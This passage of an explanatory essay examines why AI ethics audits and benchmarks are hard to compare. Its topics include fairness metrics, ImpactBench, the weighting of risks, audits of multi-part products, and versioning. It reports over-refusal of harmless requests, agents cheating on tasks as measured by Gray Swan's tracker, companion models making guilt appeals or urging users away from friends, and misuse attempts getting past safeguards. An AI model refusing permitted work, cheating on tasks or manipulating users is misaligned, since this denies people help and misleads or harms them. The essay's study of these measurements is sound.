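If two groups have the same t and f but different b, their precision must differ unless the ranker never accepts an unqualified person. Better software can shrink the gap by lowering f but can't remove the conflict. To reach 89% precision in group B while still accepting 16 qualified people, the ranker could accept only two of the 80 unqualified ones. An unqualified person would then have a 10% chance of an interview in group A and a 2.5% chance in group B. Equal selection rates would make precision in group B worse, since the ranker would have to accept 45 people from a group with only 20 qualified members.

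Which measure matters more depends on the use. In triage, the equivalent of "qualified" is "needs emergency care". A missed emergency can kill, so it's most important that the assistant catches the same share of emergencies in both groups. Its lower precision in group B means that a larger share of the people it sends to hospital don't need emergency care, which is less serious.

Suppose the companion's maker uses similar software to guess which users have broken its rules, and closes their accounts. Missing a rule-breaker may do little harm, while a false accusation takes away what may be a lonely person's main source of company. With the same figures, 11% of the accounts closed in group A and 33% of those closed in group B would belong to innocent people. Equalising precision seems more important in this case.

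Hiring is harder because both measures matter. A qualified applicant wants the same chance as any other qualified applicant. But if a third of the candidates from group B turn out to be unqualified, managers may start to distrust all of them.

An audit of hiring could therefore report equal error rates, an audit of account closures could report equal precision, and each auditor could reasonably call the result fair. Ranking the two systems by their "fairness gap" would mean comparing different quantities.

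### The same format on different scales

Even when two tests measure roughly the same thing, their scores may not match. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues on over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. The same model refused between 13% and 58% of requests, depending on the benchmark. A model that refuses 20% of requests on a benchmark that tends to produce few refusals could therefore be more restrictive than one that refuses 50% on a benchmark that tends to produce many.

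*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to put many kinds of effect on people into one format, using 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric concerns one good or bad behaviour, such as encouraging a user to keep up friendships or making value judgements for them. A language model plays a user for six turns and tries to provoke a failure, and another language model judges whether the behaviour occurred. The tested model passes if it shows a good behaviour or avoids a bad one.

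Ten leading models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. The majority view of human experts matched the automated judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, which is decent agreement for questions like these.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that pass rates are comparable across domains because all metrics share the same form and process. This makes the results more uniform than those from unrelated benchmarks, but it doesn't make the failures equally serious. A model that writes a pupil's essay and a model that urges a lonely user to drop her friends would each fail one metric. Some failures may also be easier to provoke than others. If models passed 60% of privacy tests and 40% of learning tests, they might be worse at supporting learning than at protecting privacy, or the simulated users might be better at getting them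 to do homework.

### Scenarios behind an average

Coverage is difficult to compare because the full range of uses is unknown. Nobody has a list of everything people do with a companion app, for example, so assessors can't sample uses at random. They test the ones they have thought of or can easily obtain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks. In 27% of cases the developers had relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever material was easy to get, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a correct margin of error accounts only for chance in choosing the sample, not for uses that could never have been chosen.

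ImpactBench has three basic scenarios per metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, so each model has six conversations per metric. A model that passes all six could still have a true failure rate of almost 40%, even if those conversations were a random sample of relevant ones. The overall averages are much more precise because they use 4,854 conversations per model, but they describe those conversations and may not reflect anyone's daily use.

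Averages also hide the worst results. In an earlier version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that models avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations about learning and skills, compared with 53.1% overall. Readers can find such results because the public site links the totals to individual metrics and transcripts.

An average score can hide differences between applications. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests, gives as its main figure for cheating by AI agents the mean across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 8.0%. The model would get that score if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, in which case every user should expect occasional cheating. It would also get that score if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. Most users would then have no reason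 to worry, but anyone whose work resembles those two scenarios shouldn't use the model at all. An employer needs the 25 separate results to tell which case applies.

Reporting the worst scenario helps, but it creates a problem for comparisons. If each scenario has an independent 5% chance of exposing a serious fault, an assessor who tests 40 scenarios has an 87% chance of finding at least one, compared with 23% for an assessor who tests five. Ranking systems by their worst result would therefore favour those tested on fewer scenarios. The regulator needs to know how many scenarios each auditor tried, and how they chose them, before interpreting the worst result.

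### How much each value counts

Suppose assessors met the first three conditions and scored the ranker and the companion on two risks, from 0 (none) to 10 (worst). The scores here are invented. The last two columns give each application's total when unfair treatment counts for 60% and when it counts for 40%.

| | Unfair treatment | Emotional dependence | Total at 60/40 | Total at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
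| Résumé ranker | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Companion app | 2 | 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Whether the ranker or the companion is worse depends on which of the two sets of weights is used. More testing can't settle which set is right, because nobody disputes the scores.

Actual model rankings on ImpactBench also changed with the weights, the choice of benchmark and the age of the simulated user. Its metrics also contain judgements that people can reject. For example, they count completing a student's task without any teaching as harmful. Many parents would agree, but an adult student with an assignment due at midnight may see the unwanted lesson as the failure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that one group's criteria may not suit other cultures, and that people who agree on a broad idea can still disagree about where affirmation becomes harmful flattery.

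*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that many harms exist only in relation to competing values, and that conflicts between those values surface only in concrete contexts. Almost everyone will say they value both teenagers' privacy and their safety, but people will disagree about whether the maker of an AI companion should show a fifteen-year-old's messages to her parents after she mentions not eating.

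Adan and colleagues cite research showing that ideas of fairness developed in Western settings often fail to transfer elsewhere. Choosing a test is a problem even within one language. In *大语言模型伦理评估中文数据集研究综述*, Tian Xiaoyu and colleagues (田, 2026) reviewed 50 Chinese-language datasets, released between August 2021 and March 2025, for testing the ethics of language models. They compared the datasets' domains and ethical scenarios, among other things, because researchers lacked a systematic comparison and had trouble choosing a suitable dataset.

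But the number of datasets doesn't measure how far Chinese judgements differ from anyone else's. Developers may have written new tests because translated ones missed local concerns, or because the translations were clumsy. Researchers could measure the difference by giving people in several countries the same cases, such as the bedtime guilt appeal, and comparing their verdicts and reasons. There are good reasons to expect disagreement about weights, but much less evidence of its size.

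### Common weights or local ones

The best argument for fixed common weights is that companies would otherwise choose their own. The companion's maker could give emotional dependence a weight near zero and report an excellent total score. Common weights also reflect the idea that people matter equally, so an unfair rejection counts as much in Nairobi as in London. Regulators compare applications even without a formula. A regulator who has only one inspector and sends them to the employer has given hiring priority over companionship, and published weights would at least let people object to that priority.

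Supporters of local weights can reply that the same error does more harm in some places than in others. In Yamin and colleagues' example, a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital can reasonably weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals differently. Common weights also raise the question of who would set them. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to set an evaluation's framework, including what counts as harm and which metrics to use, from the authority to contribute tasks, data or languages within a framework that others have set. The countries and companies that already run most of the tests would probably set the common weights, and everyone else might be limited to contributions such as translating the questions.

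However, local weights don't always reflect the views of the people affected. A government that gives privacy no weight may never have asked its citizens, and an employer's own weights reflect only the employer's priorities. Local weights are convincing only if job applicants, patients and users help to set them.

One compromise is to agree on a few limits and leave the other weights open. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a formula of this kind in AgentPex, a tool that looks for failures in the records of AI agents' work:

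final score = the lower of (lowest critical score) and (weighted average of all scores)

Critical checks have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and minor ones 1. On a scale where 100 is best, the companion might score 20 for guilt appeals (critical), 90 for factual accuracy (important) and 95 for speed (minor). The weighted average is about 56, but the final score is capped at 20, the score for guilt appeals. Different countries could change the weights for accuracy and speed without raising the final score above 20.

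People would still have to agree on which checks are critical, and companies would lobby hard over that list. But it is probably easier to agree on a short list of intolerable results than on an exact weight for everything.

### Products assembled from audited parts

Many AI products combine several systems. Imagine that an employer uses one program to screen out incomplete applications, the ranker to choose among the rest, and a third program to score video interviews. Three auditors each examine one stage and find that women who reach it get through at 0.9 times the rate of men. Every stage passes the four-fifths rule. But the ratios multiply, so for the whole process the figure is

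0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

and the process fails. If a rival sells all three steps as a single product with a ratio of 0.78, its one audit will look worse than any of the employer's three, although its product is better for women.

Assessors have no common method for such products. In the August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues, which counted the 28-plus approaches and 33 qualities mentioned earlier, under 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. "Lack of bias" appears as a quality in 45% of the documents, "fairness" in 31% and "non-discrimination" in 26%. Some audits may be checking the same thing under different names, and others different things under the same name, which is the problem of construct validity again. (The review covers publications in English that the researchers found by late 2024, so it misses newer methods.)

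All the audits in the review cover the system around the model as well as the model itself, but only about 10% of the documents assess compatibility, meaning whether connected parts work properly together. One audit was meant to examine systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only how well the models performed. When a product was built on a general-purpose model, audits tended to study the model's risks and the product's risks separately, and the two companies involved rarely worked together. An auditor comparing two assembled products would need to test both from end to end with real inputs, even if every component already had a certificate.

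### Systems and tests that change

Davis and colleagues begin with the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft that killed 346 people. Boeing had updated control software and put it into use without adequate review, which contributed to the crashes. AI products can change more often than aircraft, and sometimes the company selling the product doesn't decide when. Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. A firm in that position may have to switch to another model within days, before anyone can repeat the audit.

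Auditors rarely examine two applications on the same day, which can make the results hard to compare. If a ranker was audited in March and a companion app in November, the March figure may be out of date, and the regulator can't assume that the ranker has since got better or worse.

The tests change as well. There are plans to add metrics to ImpactBench and to revise or retire old ones. This keeps the benchmark relevant, but a score of 60% next year may not mean the same as 60% this year. Scores should therefore be published with the versions of both the system and the test.

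Auditors can also keep a fixed set of scenarios and rerun it after every change to the system. If the callback gap on the same 5,000 pairs of résumés moves from one point to four, and the change is too large to be due to chance, the system itself has changed. The pairs have to stay secret so that they don't end up in training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its own test items private. Even a secret set can miss new kinds of failure in a later version, much as the lie detectors described earlier missed unfamiliar lies.

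### Comparisons that still work

Comparison works best within a narrow use. An auditor can test two résumé rankers for the same kind of job on the same paired résumés in the same week, which comes close to meeting the first three conditions. A sector, the grouping people often suggest, is usually too broad. A bank's tool for monitoring call-centre staff and its tool for writing loan memos belong to the same sector, but their use can wrong different people in different ways. Even within a narrow use, if one ranker has a smaller callback gap and the other handles appeals better, the comparison depends on how much weight each measure gets.

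Assessors can also publish a separate result for each risk instead of a total. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a display that colours each area from red, if a system consistently undermines it, to green, if the system consistently supports it. An "AI Nutrition Label" then summarises each model for parents, teachers and others who don't read benchmark papers.

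Sometimes a profile makes the weights irrelevant. On Gray Swan's tracker, where lower scores are better, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Neon on all three of these measures:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra comes out ahead on these three risks however someone weights them, though other measures could give a different result. Readers can compare the models along each row, but they shouldn't compare the figures within a column, because the misuse figures are the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, while the cheating figure is a share of runs. Gemini's scores of 8.0 for cheating and 6.2 for possible help with biological weapons therefore don't show that its cheating is the bigger danger.

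Labels and colours can mislead readers into comparing ethics risks across applications. A nutrition label works for food because a gram of salt is the same in soup and in bread. Red squares for learning and for physical safety share no such unit, but many readers will still count them to compare applications.

A more modest step is for assessors to report their scenarios in a common way. Choong and colleagues want them to publish the elements of each scenario, including the users, expected impacts and objective of the test, and to explain how they chose or generated it. Assessors would also state whether they started from risks or benefits, and whether they put individuals' or the organisation's needs first. Choong and colleagues think even hospitals and intelligence agencies could share their general scenarios without revealing sensitive data. They accept that like-for-like comparisons may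 be exceedingly difficult in the real world.

Better reporting would show the regulator why the two reports can't be ranked by their scores, even though it couldn't convert guilt appeals into callback points. The regulator could then ask questions that mean much the same in both uses, such as how many people the system affects, whether they can refuse it, whether they would notice the wrong, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards. Applicants can't easily refuse the ranker and can't see a four-point gap, while users chose the companion and can at least see each guilt appeal, if not their growing dependence, which is a reason to send the inspector to the employer. Someone more worried about lonely teenagers could still disagree, and would know which of the regulator's reasons to challenge.
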